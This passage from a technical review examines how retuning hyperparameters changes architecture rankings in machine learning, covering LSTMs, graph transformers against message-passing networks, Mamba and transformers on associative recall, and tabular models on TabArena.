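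Most of the improvement came from regularisation, the measures that stop a network from memorising its training text. The most important one switches off a random half of the weights that connect the LSTM's state at one word to its state at the next. When Merity and colleagues removed it, perplexity on Penn Treebank rose from 57.3 to 68.9, almost exactly the best LSTM score from before the retests. That change moves the LSTM from ahead of the published RHN and NAS networks to behind both. Merity and colleagues note that the technique would also work on other recurrent cells, but they did not retrain the RHN and NAS networks with it. Their result therefore shows how undertrained the LSTM had been, but not how the three would rank if all of them used the technique.

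A year later, the same team returned to the Enwik8 question in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018). They trained a three-layer LSTM with 47 million weights for 50 epochs and reached 1.232 bits per character, better than the large RHN's 1.27. During training, they propagated errors back through 200 characters, whereas both Zilly and colleagues and the DeepMind team had used 50. The LSTM's earlier deficit on Enwik8 was therefore not a limit of the architecture, but the RHN might also have improved with the longer window.

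### Capacity and ease of training

If careful tuning removes most of the differences between recurrent networks, the cells may differ mainly in how hard they are to train. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) argued this in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* before either retest, and their work led Melis and colleagues to compare networks with equal numbers of weights.

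Collins and colleagues measured capacity with a memorisation task. They gave a network b random inputs, each with a random label of 0 or 1, and trained it to reproduce the labels. If it gets a fraction p of them right, the information it has stored, in bits, is

I = b + b × [p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

A network has stored b bits if it gets every label right and none if it gets half of them right. The tuner adjusted b along with the other hyperparameters to maximize I. Six recurrent architectures, including the LSTM and a plain recurrent network without gates, stored between 3 and 6 bits per weight, or about 5 on average. The plain network stored slightly more than the LSTM. On text8, another character-prediction task, all six performed almost identically when they had the same number of weights.

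The architectures differed much more on tasks that are hard to learn, such as adding numbers written as text. The plain network needed far more trials to find good settings, and its best score on the addition task was still improving after more than 2,400 trials. To imitate a researcher without a tuner, Collins and colleagues also tried 1,000 random configurations of each architecture on a bracket-counting task. With one layer, training diverged in 12.0% of trials for the LSTM, 21.5% for the plain network, and 56.7% for the IRNN, a plain network with special initial weights. A team with a small tuning budget would probably rank these networks by how easily they train, and might mistake that for a difference in what they can represent.

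Collins and colleagues tested neither the RHN nor the NAS cell, and they do not claim to have trained any network perfectly, even though their experiments took the equivalent of thousands of years on a single processor. Networks that can store equal amounts of information may also differ in what they can compute. Collins and colleagues found the LSTM about equal in capacity to the GRU, a similar cell with fewer gates. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that when numbers have finite precision, an LSTM can count without an upper limit, unlike a GRU. Tuning would not remove this difference, but it matters only for tasks that require such counting.

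### Later recurrent networks

A newer recurrent network, the Mogrifier, eventually beat a carefully tuned LSTM. In this network, the current word and the previous output rescale each other several times before they enter an LSTM. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) reports a perplexity on Penn Treebank about 3.5 points lower than that of its own LSTM baseline, and that baseline was much better than any LSTM reported before. The inventors ran both models, so they may have spent more effort on the Mogrifier, but a weak baseline like those of 2016 cannot explain its lead.

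In *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, Melis (2022) then retrained the Mogrifier with an improved procedure and lowered its perplexity from 51.0 to 48.5. Most of the gain came from averaging each prediction over several random dropout patterns during training. A redesigned cell lowered it only slightly more, to 47.9. Both results are better than the 54.5 published for Transformer-XL, a transformer of the same size. However, Melis did not retrain the transformer and warns against treating the comparison as fair.

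## Do graph transformers beat message-passing networks?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. Message-passing networks, the standard networks for graphs, pass information along the edges. In 2022, transformers appeared to beat them easily on a benchmark that tests how well networks use information from distant nodes. In a 2023 retest, message-passing networks did better on peptides, but transformers still did better on images.

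### Messages and attention

In a message-passing network, each node v has a list of numbers, h(v), which initially describes the node itself, such as the type of atom. Each layer updates the list using the lists of the node's neighbours:

new h(v) = UPDATE( h(v), AGGREGATE{ h(u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

The classic networks differ mainly in how they aggregate. GCN takes a weighted sum, with weights that depend only on how many neighbours each node has. GINE adds the lists and feeds the sum through a small network. GatedGCN learns a gate for each edge that controls how much information passes along it.

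Information moves one edge per layer, so after L layers a node has received information from at most L edges away. The number of nodes within that distance can grow exponentially with L, but the node's vector h(v) stays the same length, so information from distant nodes may get lost, a problem called over-squashing.

In a graph transformer, each node can use information from every other node within a single layer, so compute grows with the square of the number of nodes. Attention does not use the edges, so researchers add positional encodings, which are numbers that describe each node's position in the graph. GPS, a transformer that Rampášek and colleagues published in 2022, runs message passing and global attention in parallel in every layer. Comparing GPS with GatedGCN at equal size therefore tests whether attention improves results more than using the same number of weights for message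 passing.

### The Long-Range Graph Benchmark

Transformers had little chance to show an advantage on older graph benchmarks. The molecules in the popular ZINC benchmark have only 9 to 37 atoms, and the task depends on counting small local structures. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced five datasets in which distant nodes should matter. In the table, the diameter is the number of edges between the two nodes that are furthest apart.

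| Dataset | Each graph | Average nodes | Average diameter | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func | Peptide (short chain of amino acids) | 151 | 57 | Predict its biological functions |
| Peptides-struct | The same peptides | 151 | 57 | Predict 11 measures of 3D shape |
| PascalVOC-SP | Photograph cut into regions | 479 | 28 | Name the object in each region |
| COCO-SP | Photograph cut into regions | 477 | 27 | Name the object in each region |
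| PCQM-Contact | Small molecule | 30 | 10 | Find distant atoms that touch in 3D |

"Long Range Graph Benchmark" introduced Peptides-struct as a dataset expected to benefit directly from attention, because a molecule's shape depends on interactions between distant atoms. The paper's experiments seemed to confirm this. With about 500,000 weights per network, a plain transformer had an error of 0.2529, while the best message-passing network had 0.3357. Later papers on graph transformers often copied the message-passing scores from this study.

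### The retest on peptides

Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, tuned three message-passing networks and GPS, limiting each model to 500,000 weights. The search space had three values each for dropout, depth, learning rate, the depth of the output layers and the type of positional encoding. They started from a default configuration, changed one hyperparameter at a time, and finally tried the best values together. This took at most 12 trials for a message-passing network, compared with 3⁵ = 243 for a full grid. GPS had two more hyperparameters with two values each, so it got up to 14 trials. They chose the configuration with the best validation score and trained it with four seeds.

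Peptides-func uses average precision, which is higher when a network ranks peptides with a given function above those without it. Peptides-struct uses mean absolute error, so lower is better.

| Network | Peptides-func, published | Peptides-func, retuned | Peptides-struct, published | Peptides-struct, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.593 | 0.686 | 0.3496 | 0.2460 |
| GINE | 0.550 | 0.662 | 0.3547 | 0.2473 |
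| GatedGCN | 0.607 | 0.677 | 0.3357 | 0.2477 |
| GPS | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.2500 | 0.2509 |

All three message-passing networks move from behind GPS to ahead of it on both datasets. GCN, the simplest of them, matches the best result then known on Peptides-struct. GCN's leads over GPS are several times larger than the variation between seeds. GINE's lead on Peptides-func is less certain, since the gap of 0.009 is about equal to GPS's standard deviation.

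GPS's scores hardly changed, so its inventors had probably tuned it well for peptides. They had also trained it with a learning rate that rises briefly and then falls smoothly, whereas Dwivedi and colleagues had used a different schedule for the message-passing networks. Tönshoff and colleagues trained all the models with the GPS schedule. They also fixed GCN's shortcut connections, which did not bypass the last step of each layer in the earlier code.

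### Is the output layer part of the architecture?

Most of the improvement on Peptides-struct came from the output layer. To predict a property of a whole molecule, a network usually averages the lists of all n atoms and feeds the average to an output layer. Dwivedi and colleagues had given the message-passing networks a linear output layer, a single matrix W, so that

prediction = W × (1/n) Σ h(v) = (1/n) Σ W × h(v)

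The prediction is then just an average of separate contributions from the atoms. Such a network can't easily represent even the square of a molecule-wide average, because squaring has to come after averaging. A two-layer output, with a non-linear function σ between the layers, removes this restriction:

prediction = W₂ × σ( W₁ × (1/n) Σ h(v) )

Tönshoff and colleagues tested this change while keeping every other setting from the original study. It closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct and a considerable part of it on Peptides-func. GPS performed about equally well with or without it. They suggest that GPS does not need the extra layer because each of its layers already applies a non-linear network to information from the whole graph.

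Whether changing the output layer counts as tuning depends on the claim being tested. Radosavovic and colleagues, studying image networks, treated the output layer as part of the architecture. By that convention, GCN with a linear output still loses to GPS, and the winning network is a new architecture. But the benchmark was meant to show that these tasks need communication between distant nodes, and the output layer adds no communication between nodes. Either family can easily use it, and the retest included it as an option for both. It is therefore reasonable to tune the output layer like any other nuisance hyperparameter when comparing attention with message passing.

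The task does need information from the whole molecule, as the original study claimed. But averaging the atoms' features and processing the average was enough to supply that information, without attention between pairs of atoms.

### Images, where GPS kept its lead

The two image datasets use the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels and is higher for better networks.

| Network | PascalVOC-SP, published | PascalVOC-SP, retuned | COCO-SP, published | COCO-SP, retuned |
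|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.127 | 0.208 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| GINE | 0.127 | 0.272 | 0.134 | 0.213 |
| GatedGCN | 0.287 | 0.388 | 0.264 | 0.292 |
| GPS | 0.375 | 0.444 | 0.341 | 0.388 |

After retuning, GPS still comes first on both PascalVOC-SP and COCO-SP. Its lead over GatedGCN shrinks from 0.088 to 0.056 on PascalVOC-SP but grows from 0.077 to 0.096 on COCO-SP. If only the message-passing networks had been retuned, PascalVOC-SP would have looked like another reversal, because the retuned GatedGCN scores 0.013 higher than the published GPS result.

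Much of the improvement came from scaling the input features. The features of an image region span several orders of magnitude, and nearly all earlier work on the benchmark had left them unscaled. Tönshoff and colleagues subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which accounted for at least half of the gain on PascalVOC-SP for GCN, GINE and GPS, but little of GatedGCN's. Scaling also explains most of an apparent gap between GPS and CRaWl, a random-walk network that several of the same researchers had developed. CRaWl had scored 0.459 with scaled features, while GPS scored 0.375 with unscaled features and 0.444 with scaled ones.

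De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong (2026), in *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers*, tested more networks under the same protocol but reused the 2023 scores for the four above. None of the transformers they added or cited beat GCN on either peptide dataset. On PascalVOC-SP, versions of GPS with less computationally demanding attention scored between 0.379 and 0.397, close to GatedGCN's 0.388, so only full attention gave a clear lead on that dataset. Transformers also won on two sets of 3D point clouds, by about five and six points. On road networks, where no network had positional encodings, GAT, a message-passing network that weights each neighbour by attention, beat all the transformers.

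### A metric that changes the order

On PCQM-Contact, the ranking of architectures depends on how the evaluation program counts mistakes. For each atom, the network scores all the atoms that atom might touch, and the program records the rank of one it does touch. The metric, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1/rank.

Suppose atom A touches B and C, and the network ranks A's likely partners as A itself, then C, then B. B's raw rank is 3, so its reciprocal rank is 1/3. A filtered metric removes C because it is also a correct answer, so B moves up to rank 2 and its reciprocal rank becomes 1/2. An extended filter also removes A, because an atom can't be its own partner, and B's reciprocal rank becomes 1.

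Dwivedi and colleagues defined their metric as the filtered one, but their program computed the raw one. Tönshoff and colleagues scored the same predictions in all three ways:

| Network | Raw | Filtered | Extended filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.3424 | 0.3631 | 0.4526 |
| GINE | 0.3509 | 0.3725 | 0.4617 |
| GatedGCN | 0.3495 | 0.3714 | 0.4670 |
| GPS | 0.3498 | 0.3722 | 0.4703 |

GINE ranks first by a narrow margin under the raw and filtered metrics but third under the extended one, where GPS leads. The networks and their predictions are the same under all three metrics. The score of a pair is the dot product of the two atoms' vectors, which tends to give an atom a high score with itself, and this evidently lowers GPS's results more than GINE's.

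The extended filter seems the most sensible of the three, since it removes only answers that can never be right. By the same logic, the program could remove every pair of atoms within five bonds of each other, because the dataset never counts them as contacts. However, Tönshoff and colleagues chose the hyperparameters by raw score, so the extended column does not show how the networks would rank if tuned for that metric. A researcher who compared a filtered score with a raw score from an older paper would also see a gain of about two points that did not come from the network.

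### Stronger message-passing networks

The 2023 search was small, and some of the best values were at the edge of the search space. On both peptide datasets, GCN did best with 6 layers, the fewest tried, and all three message-passing networks did best with the most output layers tried.

Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, searched more widely. In 2024 the same team had found that tuned classic networks could match or beat graph transformers at classifying nodes. In the new study they added six optional techniques to GCN, GatedGCN and GIN (a close relative of GINE): edge features, normalisation, dropout, shortcut connections, positional encodings, and a small feed-forward network after each layer. The feed-forward network comes from transformers, so an enhanced layer closely resembles a transformer layer without the attention.

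Across 14 datasets, an enhanced message-passing network always ranked in the top three and came first on eight. Two of those wins are effectively ties, because the margin is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. On ogbg-molhiv, where the task is to predict whether molecules inhibit HIV, the margin is 0.0002 and the standard deviation is 0.016. On ogbg-molpcba, another molecular task, they are 0.0009 and 0.0024.

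The enhanced GCN raised the best score on Peptides-func to 0.726 with three layers, so its messages travel three bonds in peptides that average 57 bonds across. Peptides-func can therefore hardly be a test of long-range message passing, although positional encodings and the final averaging bring in wider structure.

GPS still leads on the image datasets, but by a smaller margin. The enhanced GatedGCN reached 0.426 on PascalVOC-SP and 0.380 on COCO-SP, which is 0.018 and 0.008 behind GPS. On COCO-SP, GatedGCN used 20 layers, twice the maximum in the 2023 search. On PascalVOC-SP, it had 559,000 weights, somewhat more than the benchmark's limit.

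It is unclear whether Luo and colleagues tuned the transformers as thoroughly as the message-passing networks. They took the transformers' scores from earlier papers and leaderboards. They report that they also retrained the transformers with the same search space, and that no retrained score beat the published one. Reporting the better score favors the transformers, but the paper gives neither the retrained scores nor the number of trials for either type of model. If the retrained transformers fell well short of their published scores, the search may have been too small to find good hyperparameters.

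The search for the classic networks also seems to have gone beyond its stated limits. On ogbg-ppa, a set of protein networks, the final settings for all three classic networks use a learning rate of 0.0003, which is not one of the three values listed. The listed options allow more than 8,000 combinations, and the team tried some of them but doesn't say how many. The GPS scores on peptides and images come from the 2023 retest, which used at most 14 trials. The result is good evidence that message-passing networks had been undertuned, but it can't show that they would still win on eight datasets against transformers tuned as thoroughly.

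Published results overall show no clear winner. Among datasets covered by at least five papers in the November 2026 results of *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, message-passing networks held the best score on 47.2% and graph transformers on 39.1%. The balance had been stable for two years. Message passing did better on tasks about single nodes, and transformers slightly better on tasks about whole graphs. These shares reflect any unequal tuning in the underlying papers. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also finds no decisive difference in accuracy and bases the choice mainly on graph size. The peptide results contradict its claim that transformers win clearly on small graphs such as molecules. A newer benchmark, *Can You Hear Me Now?* (2025), partly avoids unequal tuning by giving every network 100 trials of Bayesian optimisation on every dataset.

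### Pretrained graph models

Since then, some researchers have turned to graph foundation models, which are trained on many graphs and then applied to new ones. In *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) compared nine of these models with classic networks on ten industry datasets, for tasks such as predicting product prices or road traffic. They used four classic architectures in two versions each, with improvements such as shortcut connections or normalisation, and gave each of the eight networks 100 trials of adaptive search per dataset. For a fine-tuned foundation model (one trained further on the new dataset), they tried only ten learning rates.

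Six of the nine models did much worse than the classic networks. These six can't predict continuous quantities, so the evidence comes from only four datasets, but on each of them the weakest classic network beat the best of the six by at least ten points. Three of the six had no tuning and the other three had ten trials, but gaps that reach 40 points or more are hard to attribute to the learning rate.

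The other three are prior-data fitted networks. Their developers train a transformer on many artificial datasets so that it learns to predict missing labels from a set of labelled examples in one pass, without changing its weights. One of them, GraphPFN, also contains message-passing layers. Used this way, with no tuning, it beat the best classic network on seven of the ten datasets. After fine-tuning, it won on all ten, by 1.0 to 8.8 points.

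More trials cannot explain GraphPFN's win, because the classic models had more. The best classic score on each dataset is the highest of eight scores, from 800 trials in total, while GraphPFN had ten trials. GraphPFN did benefit from averaging its predictions over ten passes. Platonov and colleagues tested it without averaging on eight datasets, and it still won on all of them, although its narrowest lead fell from 1.0 to 0.4 points.

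All four researchers also helped develop GraphPFN, and three helped build the benchmark, so the count of ten trials may leave out tuning they did during development. Their result is also weak evidence about the effect of attention alone, because GraphPFN combines attention, message passing and pretraining.

Tuning took a similar amount of computing time for both sides, despite the different numbers of trials. On the six datasets with published timings, 100 trials per dataset of the strongest classic network, a version of GAT, took 95 hours in total on one graphics processor. Ten trials per dataset of GraphPFN took 91 hours, not counting pretraining. Once trained, GAT took at most a quarter of a second to make its predictions for a dataset, while GraphPFN took between 6 seconds and two and a half minutes.

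## Can state-space models recall earlier input as well as transformers?

State-space models are recurrent networks that update their memory by a linear rule, so graphics processors can train them on long texts much faster than they can train an LSTM. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier word and compares each new word with all of them, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba's memory stays the same size however long the text is, and its compute grows only in proportion to the length. Early tests suggested that such networks lose details from earlier in the text in exchange for this efficiency, but more careful tuning removed much of Mamba's disadvantage.

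### How a fixed-size memory stores pairs

In Mamba-2, the second version, a layer's memory is a matrix H. At each step t, the layer uses the input to compute a value xₜ, an address bₜ and a query cₜ, which are all lists of numbers, and a decay aₜ between 0 and 1. It then updates the memory and reads from it:

Hₜ = aₜ Hₜ₋₁ + xₜ bₜᵀ

yₜ = Hₜ cₜ

Ignore the decay, and suppose the layer has stored several values xᵢ at addresses bᵢ. Reading with a query c gives

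y = Σ xᵢ (bᵢ · c)

If the addresses have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored there, because every other term is zero. But if each address is made of N numbers, at most N addresses can lie at right angles to each other, so with more than N pairs the values start to mix. DeltaNet, a related recurrent network, reduces the mixing by erasing some of what the memory already holds at an address before writing a new value there.

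### The recall test

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced a test called multi-query associative recall. The network reads a list of keys, each followed by its value, and then has to give the value for each key when the key appears again. For example, after reading

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

it should answer the queries A, C, F, E and B with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Every sequence has new random pairs, so the network cannot memorise them in its weights. The vocabulary has 8,192 symbols. Older versions of the test had fewer than 50 symbols and one query per sequence, and they were too easy to separate the architectures.

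The test reproduces a weakness that Arora and colleagues found in real language models. They compared transformers with gated convolutions such as Hyena, which combine words using long filters that stay the same for every text. About 82% of the gap in prediction quality came from words that completed a rare word pair from earlier in the same text, such as a person's surname when their full name appears a second time, though these words made up only 6.4% of the text.

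On the recall test, two-layer transformers that represented each symbol with 64 values (a width of 64) solved the task at every sequence length from 64 to 512. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. The paper did not include Mamba, but experiments in a later blog post suggested that it also performed poorly on long sequences.

A counting argument explains why memory size should matter. Suppose a list has K keys and each key can have any of v values. There are vᴷ possible lists, and the memory must end in a different state for each of them, since the network would give the same answers for two lists that led to the same state. The memory therefore needs at least

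K × log₂ v bits

Storing the values for 64 pairs, with 4,096 possible values each, takes 64 × 12 = 768 bits. Longer texts can contain more pairs, and Arora and colleagues proved that a narrow recurrent network needs memory that grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) lists a similar bound for exact recall by any recurrent network. According to *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), the state and the lists of numbers that represent words must also grow with the vocabulary.

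However, the counting bound is far too low to explain failures at the sizes in these experiments. A memory of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits, more than 20 times the 768 needed. No network uses every bit perfectly, but a failure with this much spare memory could just as well come from poor training.

### A finer grid of learning rates

Arora and colleagues trained each network with four learning rates, roughly 0.0001, 0.00046, 0.0022 and 0.01, and reported the best result. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, tested whether the learning rates that work well had been missed by these four. Their more than 3,000 training runs took about 20,000 GPU hours. The main experiments covered six architectures, six widths from 64 to 2,048, and sequences of 64 to 512 symbols with 4 to 64 pairs. They searched for the best learning rate for each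 combination and trained with three seeds.

Transformers scored well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena recalled almost nothing at most rates and almost everything in a narrow window. That window could lie between two values of the original grid. By the grid formula given earlier, the chance that one of the grid's four values falls inside a window a quarter of a decade wide is about three in eight.

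With the finer grid, two-layer Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width. Hyena also improved, but at small widths it still did much worse than the transformer. In a one-layer test with 256 symbols and 16 pairs, the smallest width that solved the task was 64 for Mamba and 1,024 for Hyena. Mamba therefore does not follow the rule that width must match sequence length, but Hyena still roughly does. Hyena may need the extra width because its filters are fixed, while the distance between a key and its query changes from one sequence to the next.

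The grid may have done less harm in the original experiments than this retest implies. Okpekpe and Orvieto used larger batches, for example 128 sequences per update instead of 8 at length 512, and batch size usually affects the best learning rate.

They conclude that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. That is a reasonable interpretation of Mamba's results with up to 64 pairs, but it cannot hold for every number of pairs. A state-space model's memory has a fixed size and must eventually run out of room, while a transformer's memory grows with the text.

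Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, show how much using a single shared learning rate can affect a comparison between two recurrent networks, Mamba-2 and a version of DeltaNet. They gave each network a memory of 1,024 numbers and tested recall of 32 pairs, with five seeds per learning rate.

| Learning rate | Mamba-2, share recalled | DeltaNet version, share recalled |
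|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.867 | 0.967 |
| 0.003 | 0.955 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.606 | 0.330 |

DeltaNet leads Mamba-2 by 10 percentage points at the lowest learning rate and by 4.5 points when each network uses its best rate. Tuning therefore removes about half of the gap but doesn't change the order. At a learning rate of 0.01, Mamba-2 leads because training collapsed on four of DeltaNet's five seeds but only two of Mamba-2's.

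### Why one layer reverses the order

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that, with a single layer, Mamba recalled 99% of the pairs and the transformer about 2%. Making the transformer wider did not help.

The one-layer transformer fails because a key and its value occupy separate positions, and linking them takes two attention layers. For example, if A goes with 4, the first layer copies A into the position of the 4. The second layer can then search for the position marked A and read the 4 from it. Mamba has a short convolution that mixes each symbol with the few before it, so the key is still available when the model processes the value. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added a short convolution to the one-layer transformer, its accuracy rose from 2% to 99%.

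Tuning the learning rate would not fix the plain one-layer transformer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in 2024 that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this kind of task. A benchmark of one-layer models would correctly rank Mamba first at that depth, but that ranking would not carry over to transformers with two or more layers.

Depth and width also affect comparisons between networks matched for number of weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested this on a copying task, in which the network has to repeat a whole string.

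| Network | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

A researcher who scaled Mamba to the transformer's size by adding layers would conclude that Mamba can hardly copy, while one who added width would report a tie with the transformer. Total memory does not explain the difference, because the 24-layer Mamba has about 45% more memory than the wide one if memory per layer is proportional to width. Either each layer needs enough memory of its own, or the deeper network is harder to train.

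Researchers disagree about how much Mamba depends on its convolution. Okpekpe and Orvieto removed it from a one-layer Mamba, tuned the learning rate, and still measured 98% recall. But *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that a two-layer Mamba without the convolution learned almost nothing. Boesch and Wee's version of Mamba-2 did not exceed 17% without it at any of three learning rates, although tuning raised a DeltaNet without a convolution from 52% to 87%. The experiments used different code and versions of the task, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

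### Is Mamba always sensitive to the learning rate?

Some later experiments still show a gap between Mamba and transformers after a search over learning rates. Arora, Rathi and colleagues gave networks 32 pairs and one query per sequence, and tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03. Transformers reached 100% accuracy, while the best Mamba reached 91% at width 256, the largest width they tried.

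Mamba could probably do better than that 91%. The experiment trained about 200 networks across seven architectures and five widths, which allows roughly six learning rates per combination. Spread over three orders of magnitude, these would be about as far apart as in the original grid. Each network also trained on only 1.6 million answers, compared with 320 million in Okpekpe and Orvieto's hardest setting, which had 64 queries per sequence. DeltaNet's results suggest the same problem. The average probability it gave to the right answer was 85% at width 64, 56% at width 128 and 85% at width 256. Greater width gives DeltaNet more memory, so the dip at width 128 must come from training.

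Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, provide more direct evidence against a general sensitivity to learning rate. They built eight-layer networks from transformer layers, Mamba layers, or a mixture of the two, and tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01. To their surprise, pure Mamba did well over a wide range of rates, though some mixtures of mostly Mamba layers performed best only in a very narrow range. The order of the architectures stayed mostly the same for rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, so in this experiment a single shared rate from that range would have given nearly the same ranking as full tuning.

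Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Okpekpe and Orvieto extended the original recall study's code, using one or two layers and single-symbol keys. Cooper and colleagues wrote their own code and used eight layers and two-symbol keys. More layers may give a network more ways to connect keys with values, so that training depends less on a precise learning rate.

The shape of the curve may also depend on the difficulty of the task. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, a small change in learning rate took Mamba from almost no recall to almost perfect recall. In the eight-layer experiments, mixtures beat pure Mamba, so Mamba's scores had less room to vary. The transformer in those experiments was also weaker, because its layers could attend only to a limited window of earlier symbols. Neither team varied these features separately, so nobody yet knows which matter.

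Researchers making a new comparison need to check how wide a range of learning rates works for each architecture in their own setup, but they do not always do so. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) compared two new designs with three versions of Mamba on a harder recall task and tried the same three learning rates for every model. The new designs won at the highest difficulty, but three rates could easily miss a narrow working range for one of the Mamba versions. The design features that helped most with recall did not improve the new models' predictions of ordinary text.

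### What a failed search can show

A failed hyperparameter search doesn't prove that an architecture is unable to do a task, because weights that solve the task may exist even if training never reaches them. Researchers need a mathematical argument to prove that, such as the counting bound or the proof about one-layer transformers, whereas one successful run is enough to prove that an architecture can represent a solution.

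Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, reports a search that failed for the transformer. Larson trained a small DeltaNet variant to remember 32 pairs in 32 kilobytes of memory, and the variant chose the right value 99.95% of the time, averaged over three seeds. A transformer with about the same number of weights scored 2.8%, slightly below the 3.1% expected from guessing.

Larson then searched for better transformer settings, testing eleven configurations with three seeds each. The configurations had two, four or six layers, up to 45 million weights instead of 14 million, one of two learning rates, and up to three times as many training steps. Each configuration's average score was between 2.8% and 3.5%.

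DeltaNet outscored the six-layer transformer by 97 percentage points on Larson's task. But the transformer can almost certainly represent the solution, since two-layer transformers solved recall with 64 pairs at almost any reasonable learning rate in Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments. Something in Larson's setup must have prevented training from finding it. One possible cause is that each pair was spread over seven symbols instead of two. Larson leaves the cause open and rightly declines to compare the memory efficiency of the two architectures.

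The failure rules out little because there were so few runs. Even if the 33 runs had been independent random draws from one search space, their failure would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9% of such draws succeed. Three seeds are also few for a configuration that rarely succeeds. If it works on one seed in ten, all three runs will fail 73% of the time.

Some recall experiments have success rates as low as one in ten. Boesch and Wee gave networks four pairs, followed by irrelevant symbols and then a single query. They trained three recurrent architectures, including Mamba-2 and DeltaNet, at three sequence lengths with five seeds each. All 45 runs scored about 2%, which is no better than guessing, while a transformer scored 100% every time. The memory was large enough, since DeltaNet had recalled 32 pairs with a smaller one.

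They then changed only the training data, varying the distance between the pairs and the query from batch to batch. On sequences of 64 symbols, the same DeltaNet network exceeded 80% accuracy on seven of ten seeds and reached 100% on several. When they instead added more queries to each sequence and kept the distance fixed, one of ten seeds succeeded.

On longer sequences of 512 symbols, training failed on all six seeds when the distance increased on a fixed timetable, but succeeded on all six when it increased only while the network's accuracy stayed high. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) reports that state-space models recall and copy much better when their starting weights make them imitate a form of attention.

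The new training data also caused the transformer to fail in some runs. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, a transformer that learned a separate encoding for each position scored about 5% on all five seeds when the distance varied. With rotary encodings, which depend only on the distance between two symbols, it succeeded on six of ten seeds. When distances were fixed, DeltaNet had failed on every seed and the transformer on none. With varied distances, DeltaNet would have ranked far ahead if Boesch and Wee had tested only the older, per-position encoding.

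## Does retuning reorder models for tables, time series and medical images?

Retuning also changes model rankings for tables, time series and medical images. In prediction from tables, the best model depends on whether researchers use default settings, tune each model, or combine many tuned versions of each. In long-term forecasting, most of the leads reported for successive models disappeared when the models were retested under the same conditions. In medical imaging, a well-configured convolutional network from 2018 beat newer transformers on almost every dataset.

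### Neural networks and boosted trees on tables

In a typical table, each row describes one example, such as a customer, and a model predicts one column from the others. The usual choice is gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models, including gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, on 51 datasets. For most models, it tested the default configuration and 200 random ones. It scored each configuration by training it eight times, each time holding out a different eighth of the training data for validation.

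They then ranked up to three versions of each model: the default configuration, the configuration with the best validation score, and an ensemble, which is a weighted average of the predictions of several configurations. Ratings use the Elo scale, with a default random forest (an older tree method) fixed at 1,000.

| Model | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 |
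| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 |
| ModernNCA | Neural network | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |

With default settings, CatBoost leads, the three neural networks follow, and the other two boosted-tree models come last. Tuning lifts LightGBM from sixth to third and drops RealMLP from fourth to sixth. Ensembling then moves RealMLP from sixth to first and CatBoost from first to fourth. TabM is second in all three cases. RealMLP would be expected to beat CatBoost in about 33% of pairings when both are tuned and 61% when both are ensembled.

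Running more trials reorders the models. Going from one configuration to 201 adds 244 points to LightGBM's rating but only 43 to CatBoost's, whose default settings are already good. Ensembling reorders them again without further trials, because it reuses configurations from the same search. It adds 220 points to RealMLP's rating and 14 to CatBoost's. Averaging helps most when the configurations make different mistakes, and RealMLP's may do so more often than CatBoost's.

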